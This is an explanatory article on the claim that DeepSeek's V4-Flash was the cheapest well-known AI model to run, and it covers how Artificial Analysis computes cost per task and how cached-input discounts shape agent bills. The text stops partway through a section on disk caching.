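# DeepSeek V4-Flash and the claim that it was the cheapest well-known AI model to run

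## What DeepSeek released and what was said about its cost

V4-Flash is a large language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. On 3 August 2026, three days after the official version came out, the news agency Reuters reported that V4-Flash was by far the cheapest of the world's well-known models to run. Reuters took its figures from Artificial Analysis, a San Francisco firm that tests AI models on benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a set way of marking them). The firm estimated that V4-Flash cost about 3 cents per task on average, compared with 86 cents for Kimi K3 from DeepSeek's Chinese rival Moonshot AI, $1.86 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $3.15 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. AsiaOne published the full Reuters report as *DeepSeek's new AI model is by far the cheapest of well-known models* (2026). Reuters wrote "per test" where Artificial Analysis writes "per task", but the two mean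 the same thing.

On these numbers, Fable 5 cost 105 times as much as V4-Flash, GPT-5.6 Sol 62 times and Kimi K3 nearly 29 times. These multiples are approximate because V4-Flash's cost of three cents is rounded. The unrounded cost could be anywhere from 2.5 to 3.5 cents, so the multiple for Fable 5 could be anywhere from 90 to 126. That range hardly matters to someone choosing between those two models, but rounding matters a good deal when the rival's cost is close to V4-Flash's. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* gives a cost of 5 cents per task for GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheaper OpenAI model that was not in the Reuters comparison.

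### DeepSeek before V4

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in Hangzhou in July 2023 as an offshoot of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund he had co-founded eight years earlier. High-Flyer funded the research. Few people outside the field had heard of DeepSeek until 20 January 2025, when it released a free chatbot app and R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. Within a week the app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store.

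The stock market reacted on 27 January. Shares in Nvidia, which designs the chips most AI companies use to train and run their models, had fallen 17% by the close. Its market value dropped by almost $600 billion, the largest one-day loss any US company had suffered, according to NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap*. That value had grown by nearly $3 trillion in three years, McKenna (2025) noted that day in *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap as Chinese AI startup DeepSeek*. If a small Chinese company could build a competitive model cheaply, investors had reason to ask whether American companies needed to spend so much on chips.

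By 2026, DeepSeek was competing with the Chinese start-ups Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.AI, and with the large technology groups Alibaba and ByteDance, for businesses that want to use AI in bulk at low cost. Reuters described V4-Flash as an attempt to regain momentum with very low prices. DeepSeek had other reasons to welcome publicity about its low prices. It had recently taken its first outside investment, which The Next Web's *DeepSeek’s V4-Flash is the cheapest well-known AI model to run* put at more than $7 billion, and Reuters' sources said that it was preparing for a possible stock-market listing.

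### How companies sell a model

A business that wants to build on a model usually pays to use it through an API, an interface that lets a program send text to the model and receive its output. The provider charges by the token, and a million tokens is about 750,000 English words. Providers charge less for input tokens, the text the customer sends, than for output tokens, the text the model produces. Output includes the model's reasoning, which can be much longer than the answer itself.

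At launch, V4-Flash cost $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.28 per million output tokens. If a customer sends a 7,500-word report (10,000 tokens) and the model writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning and summary, the input costs 0.14 cents and the output 0.056 cents, for a total of about a fifth of a cent.

Prices per token can mislead because models use different numbers of tokens on the same job. A low-priced model that reasons at length may cost more to use than a higher-priced model that is brief. This is why Reuters led with the cost per task, which reflects both the price and the amount of text. The difference between the two measures is greatest for agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps, calling tools such as a web search or a code editor. An agent rereads the history of its work at each step, so it repeatedly sends much of the same text to the provider. DeepSeek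 charges $0.0028 per million tokens for input that it has recently processed and stored, a 98% discount, and Artificial Analysis (2026) named this discount as a key reason for the low cost per task.

Three cents is the average cost of a single task, but The Next Web misread it as the cost of running the full benchmark suite. V4-Flash produced about 206 million output tokens across Artificial Analysis's whole set of tests, and at $0.28 per million, the output alone comes to about $58. For the version that DeepSeek released in April, Artificial Analysis (2026) put the cost of a complete run of the tests as they then stood at $113.

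### What came out on 31 July

The best record of the release is DeepSeek's change log, *更新日志* (2026), which is in Chinese. On 24 April 2026 DeepSeek opened its API to preview versions of two models, the large V4-Pro and the smaller V4-Flash. On Friday 31 July it put the official version of V4-Flash into public beta, again through the API. DeepSeek seems to have used "official" to mean that the model was final and "beta" to mean that the service was open for general trial. The new version's full label is V4-Flash-0731, after its date.

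DeepSeek kept the structure and size of the April preview and redid only the post-training. Post-training comes after a model has learned from a huge body of text, and it shapes how the model reasons, follows instructions and uses tools. DeepSeek aimed the new round mainly at agent work and reported results far above those of the V4-Pro preview, a model several times larger. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* points out that DeepSeek did not disclose how the new post-training differed from the old.

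Artificial Analysis found that token prices were the same as for the April preview, although Caixin's *DeepSeek Releases Official V4-Flash Model as China’s AI Race Intensifies* (2026) reported a further reduction in API costs. The new version did use about 12% fewer output tokens on the tests. V4-Flash had therefore been cheap since April, and the news at the end of July was mainly its improved performance at the same price. Developers call both versions by the same name, deepseek-v4-flash, so a program that had been using the April preview got the new model without any code changes. Any score or cost given for "V4-Flash" before 31 July is for the weaker April preview.

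Discussions of V4-Flash's cost usually mention its mixture-of-experts design. A model's parameters are the numbers it learns in training, and an ordinary model uses all of them to process every token. A mixture of experts is made up of many sub-networks and uses only a few of them for each token. V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters and uses 13 billion of them at a time, less than 5%, which saves a great deal of computation. Some pages give the size as 304 billion. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731* (2026) gives both numbers on one page; the larger includes an add-on module that speeds up text generation by drafting several tokens ahead for the main model to check.

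V4-Flash also has open weights, so anyone can download the trained parameters and run the model themselves, or pay another company to run it for them. DeepSeek released the weights under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use, but did not release the training data. Accounts differ on when the weights became available. Artificial Analysis wrote on 31 July that it expected them in the coming weeks. On the same day, Willison (2026), in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731*, linked to 167 gigabytes of files on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. NVIDIA says the weights appeared there on 30 July, perhaps because of the time difference with China. In either case, buyers depended on DeepSeek's API only briefly, if at all.

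TechNode reported that DeepSeek did not change the V4-Pro API or the models behind its app and website on 31 July. Someone who read the Reuters story on 3 August and opened DeepSeek's chatbot to try the new model would therefore have used a different one.

DeepSeek released V4-Flash on 31 July, and Microsoft's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731* (2026) uses that date as the version number. Some sources date the model to August, probably for several reasons. Most of the English-language coverage came after the weekend. Reuters wrote on Monday 3 August that the release had taken place "on Friday", and eWeek's *DeepSeek Opens V4-Flash API Public Beta With Major AI Agent Upgrade* (2026) is also dated 3 August. Caixin's story gives 31 July correctly but went online at 1:37 a.m. on 1 August, Chinese time. DeepSeek then released the official V4-Pro on 13 August, this time in the app and on the website as well,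 and an account of the whole V4 family may give that date for both models. NVIDIA added V4-Flash to its catalogues on 13 and 17 August. DeepSeek released a successor with a different design, V4.1-Flash, on 10 September, while the Reuters comparison describes the market at the beginning of August.

### Who Artificial Analysis is

The claim rests on the work of one firm, Artificial Analysis, which Micah Hill-Smith and George Cameron started as a side project in 2023. Hill-Smith was building an AI assistant for legal research and found almost no one who independently tested models and compared their quality with their speed and cost. The site went online in January 2024. The founders employed just over 20 people two years later, when they described the business in an interview, Latent Space's *Artificial Analysis* (2026).

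The firm publishes its rankings for free. It earns money by selling large companies subscriptions to its reports on which models to use and how to run them, and by running private tests for customers, including AI companies that want to know how their own products perform. Hill-Smith said that "no one pays to be on the website", and Cameron said that nobody can pay for a better result.

Artificial Analysis' *The benchmark of AI* names the firm's backers, who include the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, the computer scientist Andrew Ng, Adam D'Angelo of the question-and-answer site Quora, and Clem Delangue of Hugging Face. A recruiter's profile, Standout's *Artificial Analysis*, gives the total raised as $3.5 million, though it is a weak source for that figure. It also links Friedman to Meta and D'Angelo to OpenAI. Shawn Wang is also a backer, and he conducted the Latent Space interview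 in which the founders explained their independence.

None of this gives much reason to suspect a bias towards DeepSeek, because the known ties are mostly to American companies, some of them its direct competitors. The more general concern is that Artificial Analysis sells services to the industry it ranks. Its main safeguard is what it calls the mystery shopper policy. A company could give a known tester a better model than the one it sells to the public, so Artificial Analysis repeats its tests through accounts that nobody can trace to it. Anyone with the hardware can also repeat the quality tests on V4-Flash, because its weights are public. The public weights don't allow the same check on cost, which depends on DeepSeek's prices, and DeepSeek can change those at any time.

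### What to settle before relying on the figure

A buyer who reads "3 cents against $3.15" still has to answer these questions:

- Does the work resemble the tests? The figure is an average over the tasks in Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines nine benchmarks in coding, reasoning and office work. A company that summarises short letters will pay less per job, and one that runs agents for hours will pay more. The gap between two models may also widen or narrow with the kind of work.

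- Is V4-Flash good enough for the job? All three rivals in the Reuters comparison scored higher on the same index, Kimi K3 by seven points and the other two by at least nine. A cheap answer that a person has to correct is no longer cheap.

- Cheapest among which models? "Well-known" has no fixed meaning. Gemini 3.6 Flash, Google's model with the same score as V4-Flash, cost 50 cents per task, about 17 times as much. GPT-5.6 Luna scored one point more and cost 5 cents. Artificial Analysis put V4-Flash about 60% below Luna on the day of the release, whereas the rounded figures of 3 and 5 cents suggest 40%. And in April two older open-weights models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B and DeepSeek's own V3.2, were cheaper to run through the whole index than the V4-Flash preview, at $67 and $71 against $113.

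- At what price, and for how long? The 3 cents reflect DeepSeek's launch price, which the company replaced on 17 August with a dearer tariff that varies by time of day. Whether the launch price ever covered the cost of running the model is a separate question, and it matters to anyone who plans to depend on the service for years.

- Who will run the model? Artificial Analysis measured the cost on DeepSeek's own API, with the 98% discount on repeated input. Most of the industry gives 90%. The same model from another provider, or on a company's own machines, produces a different bill.

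## How the cost per task is calculated

Artificial Analysis began publishing a cost per task on 16 June 2026, about six weeks before V4-Flash came out. It introduced the figure with version 4.1 of the Intelligence Index, in which Artificial Analysis (2026) gave more weight to agent work. The firm kept that version until 6 August, so the costs that Reuters reported on 3 August all come from that version.

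The firm runs a model through nine evaluations and collects the token counts that the provider reports. It separates new input, cached input and output, counts reasoning as output, and multiplies each count by its list price. It also adds the premium that some providers charge on input they store for reuse. For GPT-5.6, that premium is 25%, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026). Dollars are a better basis for comparison than tokens because each company splits text into tokens differently, so a page that is 500 tokens in one model may be 600 in another.

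The evaluations vary widely in their number of tasks and in how long each task takes. The weights below come from the June announcement, and the task counts come from Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, which has no count for SciCode.

| Evaluation | What the model has to do | Weight | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA v2 | Do office work from 44 occupations and submit it as files | 20% | 220 |
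| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Do software, data and security work at a command line | 16% | 89 |
| τ³-Bench Banking | Help a bank's customers by looking up rules and changing accounts | 14% | 97 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer very hard academic questions | 12% | 2,158 |
| AA-Omniscience | Answer factual questions, or admit to not knowing | 12% | 6,000 |
| SciCode | Write Python code for scientific problems | 8% | – |
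| GPQA Diamond | Answer multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry | 6% | 198 |
| AA-LCR | Answer questions about sets of documents some 100,000 tokens long | 6% | 100 |
| CritPt | Solve research-level physics problems | 6% | 70 |

A GDPval-AA task can take up to 250 turns, during which the model searches the web and runs code. In the banking test, the model has to find the right rule among about 700 policy documents before it acts on an account. An AA-Omniscience question needs only one short answer.

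### Which average gives 3 cents

Artificial Analysis has described the last step of the calculation in two ways. In the June announcement it took the total cost of the run and divided it by the total number of tasks. The formal definition in Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking Methodology* is a weighted average. Here the firm works out the average cost of a task within each evaluation, and then combines the nine averages using the Index weights:

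$$\text{cost per task} = \sum_i w_i \times \frac{C_i}{n_i}$$

In this formula, *w* is an evaluation's weight, *C* is the cost of all the tokens the model used on it, and *n* is its number of tasks. For example, reading 100,000 tokens of new input for an AA-LCR question costs 1.4 cents at V4-Flash's launch price, and writing 10,000 tokens would add 0.28 cents. If AA-LCR questions averaged 1.68 cents each, the evaluation would contribute 0.1 cents to the final figure at its weight of 6%.

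The choice of average matters a great deal, because most of the tasks are short questions that carry little weight. The eight evaluations with a known count have 8,932 tasks in total. AA-Omniscience accounts for two thirds of the tasks and Humanity's Last Exam for nearly a quarter, but their combined weight is only 24%. GDPval-AA, Terminal-Bench and the banking test have 406 tasks, less than 5% of the total, but carry half the weight. One Terminal-Bench task affects the weighted average as much as 90 AA-Omniscience questions.

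V4-Flash's whole run cost $72.02, according to Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 (max)*. Dividing that by 8,932 tasks gives 0.8 cents per task, and adding SciCode's tasks could only lower the result. A simple average of 3 cents would require a total cost of about $268. The 3 cents that Reuters reported must therefore be the weighted average, and the wording of the June announcement was imprecise.

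An example shows how $72 and 3 cents can both be right. If questions from Humanity's Last Exam and AA-Omniscience cost an average of 0.55 cents and tasks from the other evaluations an average of 3.5 cents, the 8,158 questions cost about $45 and the other 774 tasks about $27, for a total of $72. The weighted average is 0.24 × 0.55 + 0.76 × 3.5, or 2.8 cents. The two averages are illustrative, and the real costs surely vary more from one evaluation to the next.

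Claude Fable 5's figures also suggest that the cost per task is a weighted average. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in June that running Fable 5 on Humanity's Last Exam cost about $2,200, which is roughly a dollar per question. The model's cost per task at the time was $3.25. If an AA-Omniscience question also cost a dollar, the other tasks would have to average about $27 each to produce a plain average of $3.25. Under the weighted average, they would have to average about $4, which is much more plausible.

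The figure of 3 cents per task is therefore an average for a mix in which long agent tasks count heavily. V4-Flash's average cost for a question from Humanity's Last Exam or AA-Omniscience cannot have been more than 0.9 cents, even if every other task in the run had been free. A long agent task can easily cost more than 3 cents.

### What the $72 paid for

V4-Flash produced about 210 million output tokens during its run. At $0.28 per million, they cost $58.80, or 82% of the $72.02 total. The firm's release-day announcement gave 206 million, probably the same count before rounding, which makes the share 80%.

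The calculation is sound only if the cost and the token count cover the same attempts. To reduce the effect of chance, Artificial Analysis runs each banking task and each CritPt problem five times, and each Terminal-Bench task three times. It leaves these repeats out of the run cost and the figure for output tokens per task, but doesn't say whether the total of 210 million output tokens includes them. If it does, and the 846 extra attempts averaged 50,000 output tokens each, they would account for 42 million of the total, and output would make up about 65% of the run cost. The estimate of four fifths for output's share is therefore best taken as an upper limit.

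By that calculation, at least $13 was spent on input. That would buy 94 million tokens of new input or 4.7 billion tokens of cached input, so how much text a customer can send for the same money depends heavily on the mix of the two. Input probably makes up a larger share of the 3 cents than of the $72, because the weighting favours agent tasks, which send the same input repeatedly.

The newer model's $72 is 36% less than the $113 that Artificial Analysis reported for the April preview, but some of the difference comes from changes the firm made in June. It replaced three of the tests with harder or longer versions, dropped a fourth, and began to count cached input at its discounted price.

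### Costs that move without a new test

The published cost is an estimate and can differ from the bill for the test run. Input qualifies for the cached price only if the provider still has it stored, and how often that happens can vary from day to day. Artificial Analysis therefore combines the token counts from the run with live measurements of the model's typical cache-hit rate. This is sensible because customers will usually get something close to that rate. It also means a model's cost per task can change even if nobody reruns the tests or changes a price.

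The rivals' figures changed in the weeks before the Reuters report. GPT-5.6 Sol cost $1.04 per task when it came out on 9 July, and *Four frontier launches in eight days* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gave the same figure eight days later. By 3 August it was $1.86, although OpenAI's token prices for Sol were still $5 for input and $30 for output. Fable 5 went from $3.25 in June to $2.75 in July and $3.15 in August. Artificial Analysis described Sol in early July as costing about a third as much as Fable 5, but four weeks later it cost about three fifths as much.

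A lower measured cache hit rate is a plausible cause of the rise in Sol's cost per task. Sol used about 15,000 output tokens per task, which cost 45 cents, so input already made up more than half of the $1.04. OpenAI charges ten times as much for new input as for cached input, so a fairly modest fall in the hit rate could add a lot to the input cost. A change in the token counts could also have raised the total.

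### How firm the ratios are

The ratios of 105 for Fable 5 and 62 for Sol are calculated from a V4-Flash cost of exactly 3 cents per task. Willison put V4-Flash at roughly $0.028 on the firm's cost chart, and this more precise figure raises the ratios to about 112 and 66. The table compares the effect of rounding with the effect of the date on which Artificial Analysis published the rival's cost. It uses V4-Flash's cost from 31 July throughout.

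| Rival | Date of the rival's figure | Cost per task | Ratio at 3 cents | Ratio at 2.8 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | June | $3.25 | 108 | 116 |
| Claude Fable 5 | July | $2.75 | 92 | 98 |
| Claude Fable 5 | August | $3.15 | 105 | 112 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | $1.04 | 35 | 37 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | August | $1.86 | 62 | 66 |
| Kimi K3 | July | $0.94 | 31 | 34 |
| Kimi K3 | August | $0.86 | 29 | 31 |

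For Fable 5, "about a hundred times" is a fair summary with either month's figures. The Reuters story that AsiaOne carried said "more than 100 times cheaper", which is not true with the July figure. The ratio for Sol varies much more. Rounding shifts it by a few points, but using the August cost instead of the July cost nearly doubles it, so the "60 times" figure needs a date.

Artificial Analysis put V4-Flash's cost per task about 60% below GPT-5.6 Luna's, but the rounded costs of 3 and 5 cents imply a difference of 40%. Rounding cannot fully explain the discrepancy, because even the most favourable unrounded values, 2.5 and 5.5 cents, imply only 55%. The firm may have calculated the percentage from slightly different figures. A buyer choosing between the two models would do better to calculate the difference from a sample of their own work.

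### Cheapest among which models, and at which settings

Reuters gave costs for only four models. It mentioned the scores of Gemini 3.6 Flash, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Z.AI's GLM-5.2, but not their costs. The chart behind the story covered more models. Artificial Analysis showed 26 of the 590 models in its database on its page for V4-Flash. Willison noted that three of those, MiniMax-M3, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6, cost about ten times as much as V4-Flash but scored about the same or lower.

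The same page ranked V4-Flash first out of 162 models on price, but only among models in the same price band. Artificial Analysis compares proprietary models this way, and it still listed V4-Flash as proprietary on 31 July. The band runs from 15 cents to $1 per million tokens, on a blend of three parts input to one part output. V4-Flash's blended price of 17.5 cents put it near the bottom of the band, and the comparison excluded any model priced below 15 cents.

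Many small models almost certainly cost less per task. The median model in V4-Flash's price group generated 62 million output tokens on the Index, less than a third of V4-Flash's total. At V4-Flash's prices, that output would cost about $17, compared with $59 for V4-Flash's output. A small model with a lower price per token that reasons only briefly could finish the Index for a few dollars, though it would get far more answers wrong.

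The effort setting can matter as much as the choice of model. Many models let customers choose how long they reason, and the scores Reuters quoted match the results at maximum effort. This setting is expensive for Sol. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 Sol vs Grok 4.3* lists Sol at 18 cents per task at low effort, about a tenth of the $1.86 and only six times the cost of V4-Flash. The 18 cents come from version 4.1.1 of the Index, but that should not matter much, since Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the update moved most models' scores by less than a point. Claude Opus 5 has a similar range, using about eight times as many output tokens on GDPval-AA at maximum effort as at low effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026).

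Lowering the effort also lowers the quality, so Sol at low effort would not match the score that put it nine points above V4-Flash. The effort settings still weaken the claim that V4-Flash was the cheapest. Luna cost 5 cents at maximum effort. If its cost fell as steeply as Sol's, it would cost about half a cent at low effort, well below V4-Flash at maximum. Luna is an OpenAI model, so it is hard to leave off a list of well-known models. V4-Flash has lower settings too, and a proper comparison to find the cheapest model would include them.

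Some requests to Fable 5 fall back to the older Claude Opus 4.8. In June, this happened on 9% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam and AA-Omniscience. The cost that Artificial Analysis gives for Fable 5 includes those answers, so it is the cost of the service as Anthropic sells it rather than of Fable 5 alone.

Artificial Analysis made a narrower claim than Reuters did, and one more useful to a buyer. It placed V4-Flash on the "Pareto frontier" for score and cost, which means that no other model it had tested scored at least as high for less money. There could still be cheaper models with lower scores and more expensive models with higher scores.

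### What was new in August

DeepSeek's models were already this cheap before the official V4-Flash came out. In the June announcement, Artificial Analysis singled out the preview of V4-Pro, DeepSeek's larger model, for costing 4 cents per task. Fable 5 then cost 81 times as much. In early July the firm published six more indices for fields such as law, medicine and finance, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium* highlighted the costs. The April preview of V4-Flash cost less than 4 cents per task on all six. On the strategy and operations index, Fable 5 cost $3.48 per task, 116 times as much as V4-Pro at 3 cents.

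A headline about a hundredfold cost difference would therefore have been accurate a month earlier. The official V4-Flash cost about a cent less per task than V4-Pro had in June, a difference small enough to come from rounding or from the measurement changes that affected its rivals. Quality changed more, with V4-Flash scoring six points higher than the V4-Pro preview and ten points higher than its own April preview.

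### What the measure leaves out

The formula covers only the cost of tokens. An agent in GDPval-AA can also search the web through a commercial service and run code on rented machines, and a company building a similar agent would have to pay for both. These costs would be about the same for any model. If Fable 5 and V4-Flash each cost one cent more per task, the ratio between their costs would fall from 105 to 79.

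Artificial Analysis also divides the cost by the number of tasks, including those the model gets wrong. V4-Flash passed 79% of the Terminal-Bench tasks, 37% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam and 31% of the banking tasks. If a customer could spot every failure immediately and each retry had the same chance of success, each success on the banking tasks would take about three attempts. More expensive models also fail, so counting only successes reduces the cost gap but doesn't eliminate it. Fable 5 got 53% on Humanity's Last Exam. If it cost 105 times as much as V4-Flash per question on that test, as it does per task overall, it would cost about 73 times as much per correct answer.

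Spotting the failures is usually the expensive part. If an employee who costs $30 an hour spends two minutes checking each result, that adds a dollar per task. The total becomes $1.03 with V4-Flash and $4.15 with Fable 5, so Fable 5 costs about 4 times as much instead of 105 times. If V4-Flash's work needed about six more minutes of checking or correction per task than Fable 5's, the saving would disappear. V4-Flash saves 2 cents per task compared with Luna, which would pay for less than three seconds of the employee's time. The cost per task is most informative for work that a program can check, such as code with a good set of tests.

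The cost per task also excludes speed, which Artificial Analysis reports separately as time per task. In June, the leading models ranged from 1.5 minutes for Grok 4.3 to 13.5 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.6. On 31 July, the firm did not yet have a speed for V4-Flash. Because the model's outputs are long, it would take more than three times as long to finish the Index as the median model in its price group if both ran at the same speed. That may not matter for documents processed overnight, but it could make V4-Flash at maximum effort too slow for a service where a customer is waiting for the answer.

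## How cached input changes the bill for an agent

At launch, cached input to V4-Flash cost a fiftieth as much as new input. This discount matters much more for an agent than for someone who asks a single question, because an agent sends most of its text dozens of times in one session.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains why OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, repeatedly sends the same text to the model. Codex first sends a set of instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. The model replies with a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. Codex runs the command, adds the call and its result to the end of the text, and sends the whole text back. This repeats until the model replies with a message for the user.

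Codex resends the whole conversation with each request so that OpenAI doesn't need to store it, which suits customers who don't allow OpenAI to keep their data. But the total amount of text sent grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so an agent that takes twice as many steps may send nearly four times as much text.

### How a provider reuses earlier work

For every token it reads, a model computes intermediate results called keys and values, which let it refer back to that token later. A provider can save these results in a KV cache and load them when the same text arrives again. The results for each token depend on all the tokens before it, so the provider can reuse them only if the new request begins with exactly the same text. If a paragraph appears in two requests after different openings, the model has to process it both times.

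Providers differ in how they check for cached input. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, the company computes a code from all the text up to a chosen point and checks whether it has stored the same code. Changing even one word before that point produces a different code.

DeepSeek's caching is automatic. It saves results at the end of each input and output, and at regular intervals in long texts, as DeepSeek's *Context Caching* explains. A later request gets the cached price only if it begins with an entire saved stretch. An agent that only adds to the end of its history meets this condition from the second call on.

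The discount takes longer to apply to separate questions about the same document. In DeepSeek's example, a customer sends a financial report with a request for a summary, then the same report with a question about profitability. The second request doesn't match because the saved text ends with the request for a summary. DeepSeek then detects the beginning that the two requests share and saves it separately, so the third question is the first to get the discount.

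The model still writes every answer afresh. Caching lowers the cost and shortens the wait, but has no effect on quality.

### The bill for one session

DeepSeek's bill depends on three prices and three token counts:

$$\text{bill} = \frac{p_{\text{new}}T_{\text{new}} + p_{\text{cached}}T_{\text{cached}} + p_{\text{out}}T_{\text{out}}}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

Here *p* is a price per million tokens and *T* is a number of tokens. DeepSeek launched V4-Flash at $0.14 for new input, $0.0028 for cached input and $0.28 for output.

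Suppose an agent makes 50 calls. The first sends 20,000 tokens of instructions, tool descriptions and task material. The model writes 1,000 tokens per call, and each later call adds the previous output and a 1,000-token tool result to the input. The last call therefore sends 118,000 tokens, and input over the whole session totals 3.45 million. Of those tokens, 118,000 are new and the other 3.33 million are repeats, so the hit rate (the share of input that gets the cached price) can reach 96.6%.

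| | Tokens | 98% discount | 90% discount | No caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 118,000 | 1.65¢ | 1.65¢ | 1.65¢ |
| Repeated input | 3,332,000 | 0.93¢ | 4.66¢ | 46.65¢ |
| Output | 50,000 | 1.40¢ | 1.40¢ | 1.40¢ |
| Total | 3,500,000 | 3.98¢ | 7.72¢ | 49.70¢ |

The session costs about $0.04 with DeepSeek's discount, $0.08 with the 90% discount that was usual elsewhere in mid-2026, and $0.50 with no caching. The calculation counts the model's own output as uncached input when the agent sends it back. DeepSeek caches results at the end of each output, so an agent that returns the output unchanged could reduce the cost by up to $0.007.

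These assumptions are moderate for an agent. *Context Engineering for AI Agents* (Ji, 2025) reported that the general-purpose agent Manus made about 50 tool calls per task and took in about 100 tokens for each one it produced, compared with 69 in the example. Coding agents can repeat even more of their input. *DualPath* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recorded coding tasks with an average of 157 rounds and a context of 32,700 tokens, of which only 429 were new in each round. That allows a cache hit rate of 98.7%.

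The larger discount saves more in longer sessions. A session of 10 calls would cost 0.9 cents at a 98% discount and 1.2 cents at 90%. A session of 200 calls would cost 24 cents at 98% and 72 cents at 90%. Caching lowers the price of repeated input, but the amount of repeated input still grows with the square of the number of calls.

The formula needs a fourth term for providers that charge a premium on stored input. Anthropic charges a 25% premium for its shortest storage period, as OpenAI does for GPT-5.6, which would add 0.4 cents to the 90% column. DeepSeek doesn't charge this premium.

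Other companies that host V4-Flash set their own cache discounts. Doubleword lists new input at $0.09 and output at $0.18, both below DeepSeek's launch prices, but charges $0.02 for cached input. The 50-call session would cost 8 or 9 cents there, about twice as much as with DeepSeek at launch, so a buyer who compared only the prices for new input and output would have picked the more expensive host for this job.

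### What breaks the match

A repeated token that misses the cache costs 50 times as much as one that hits it. If text near the start of the input changes on every call, the session costs 50 cents instead of 4.

Ji names a timestamp as a common cause of cache misses, especially one precise to the second at the start of the system prompt (the standing instructions at the top of each request). Editing those instructions halfway through a session has the same effect once. Another cause is software that writes out the same data with its fields in a different order each time, which changes the tokens but not the meaning. Bolin writes that Codex once had a bug of this kind and listed some of its tools in an inconsistent order. Adding or removing a tool during a session is just as costly, because the tool descriptions come near the beginning. The remedy is to keep the opening fixed and put anything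 that changes at the end.

*Don't Break the Cache* (Lumer, Nizar and colleagues, 2026) measured how caching affects the cost of web-research agents across more than 500 sessions. The baseline runs had a unique code at the start of the system prompt, which blocks reuse just as a timestamp does. Against that baseline, caching cut the cost by about 80% for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 46% for GPT-4o and 41% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of the saving came from reusing the 10,000-token system prompt, which stayed the same throughout.

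Saved results also expire. Anthropic keeps them for five minutes by default, counted from the start of the last request that used them, so they can expire during a slow tool call or a short break by the user. OpenAI guarantees 30 minutes for GPT-5.6 and later models. DeepSeek usually keeps them for a few hours to a few days but doesn't guarantee a cache hit.

A single cache miss late in a session is expensive because the history is long by then. If the fiftieth call in the example missed the cache completely, it would add 1.6 cents to the bill, a 40% increase. If the hit rate over the session fell from 96.6% to 90%, the cost would rise from 4.0 to 7.1 cents, which would cancel most of the advantage of a 98% discount over a 90% one.

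When an agent's history becomes too long, the agent can replace it with a summary, a step called compaction. The next call then matches less of the cached text, but all later calls are shorter. OpenAI advises comparing the total cost before and after compaction, since the bill can fall even when the cache hit rate falls.

### How much the discount explains the gap with GPT-5.6 Luna

Shortly before V4-Flash came out, OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80%, three weeks after Luna's launch (Axios, *DeepSeek's new bargain model accelerates AI's race to zero*, 2026). V4-Flash still cost about 60% less per task than Luna, and Artificial Analysis called DeepSeek's larger cache discount "a key driver" of that gap.

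The costs per task allow a rough check on that explanation. V4-Flash cost about 2.8 cents and Luna about 5 cents. If V4-Flash's discount on cached input were 90%, its cached input would cost five times as much. That alone would raise its total cost to 5 cents if cached input made up 0.55 cents of the original 2.8, or about a fifth. Cached input makes up 23% of the bill in the 50-call session, so a fifth is plausible for an index that gives half its weight to long agent tasks. If the true gap were 60%, Luna would cost 7 cents, and cached input would have to make up well over a third of V4-Flash's cost to explain the whole gap. The discount could therefore explain much of the gap and perhaps all of it, though OpenAI's storage premium and differences in token prices and token use also affect the comparison.

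The result held only at DeepSeek's launch prices. By late August, after the price rise, V4-Flash cost 11 cents per task, according to *DeepSeek V4 Pro gets refreshed*.

Some coverage confused the discount with the hit rate. The headline of *DeepSeek-V4-Flash正式版跑分亮相* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, attributed the model's value for money to "about 98% cache hits", although the article correctly described a 98% discount. DeepSeek sets the discount, but the hit rate depends largely on the customer's software. *Real-world cache hit*, from the makers of the coding tool Reasonix, reports that one user had a hit rate of 99.82% in a single day on V4-Flash and a bill of $1.38, against $61.06 without caching. This is an extreme case, since the prices imply more than 2,000 input tokens for every output token.

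Rivals have since offered deeper discounts. By December 2026, Anthropic was charging 2.5% of the normal input price for cached input to Claude Fable 5.2. That was $0.20 per million tokens, still about 70 times V4-Flash's launch price for cached input.

### Why DeepSeek keeps the cache on disk

DeepSeek (2024) began caching input on disk in August 2024 and charged $0.014 for cached input and $0.14 for new input. Disks cost much less than server memory, and DeepSeek could use them because the design of its models made the KV cache unusually small. For a 128,000-token request that mostly repeated earlier text, caching cut the wait for the first token from 13 seconds to half a second.

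Disks also have room for the long histories that agents produce. Wu and colleagues, many of whom work at DeepSeek, argue that memory could hold only a small fraction of these histories. The larger capacity of disks probably helps DeepSeek keep cached results for hours or days.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical paper on the V4 preview models, describes what goes on the disk. V4 keeps compressed entries for the whole text, each covering a block of 4 or 128 tokens. It also keeps full-size entries for the most recent 128 tokens, the "sliding window". DeepSeek stores all the compressed entries. Storing the full-size entries for every token as well would take about eight times as much space as the compressed ones, so the paper sets out three ways to handle them:

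- DeepSeek can store all of them, which avoids any recomputation. But a later request needs only the last 128 tokens' worth, so the system writes a great deal of data that it never reads.

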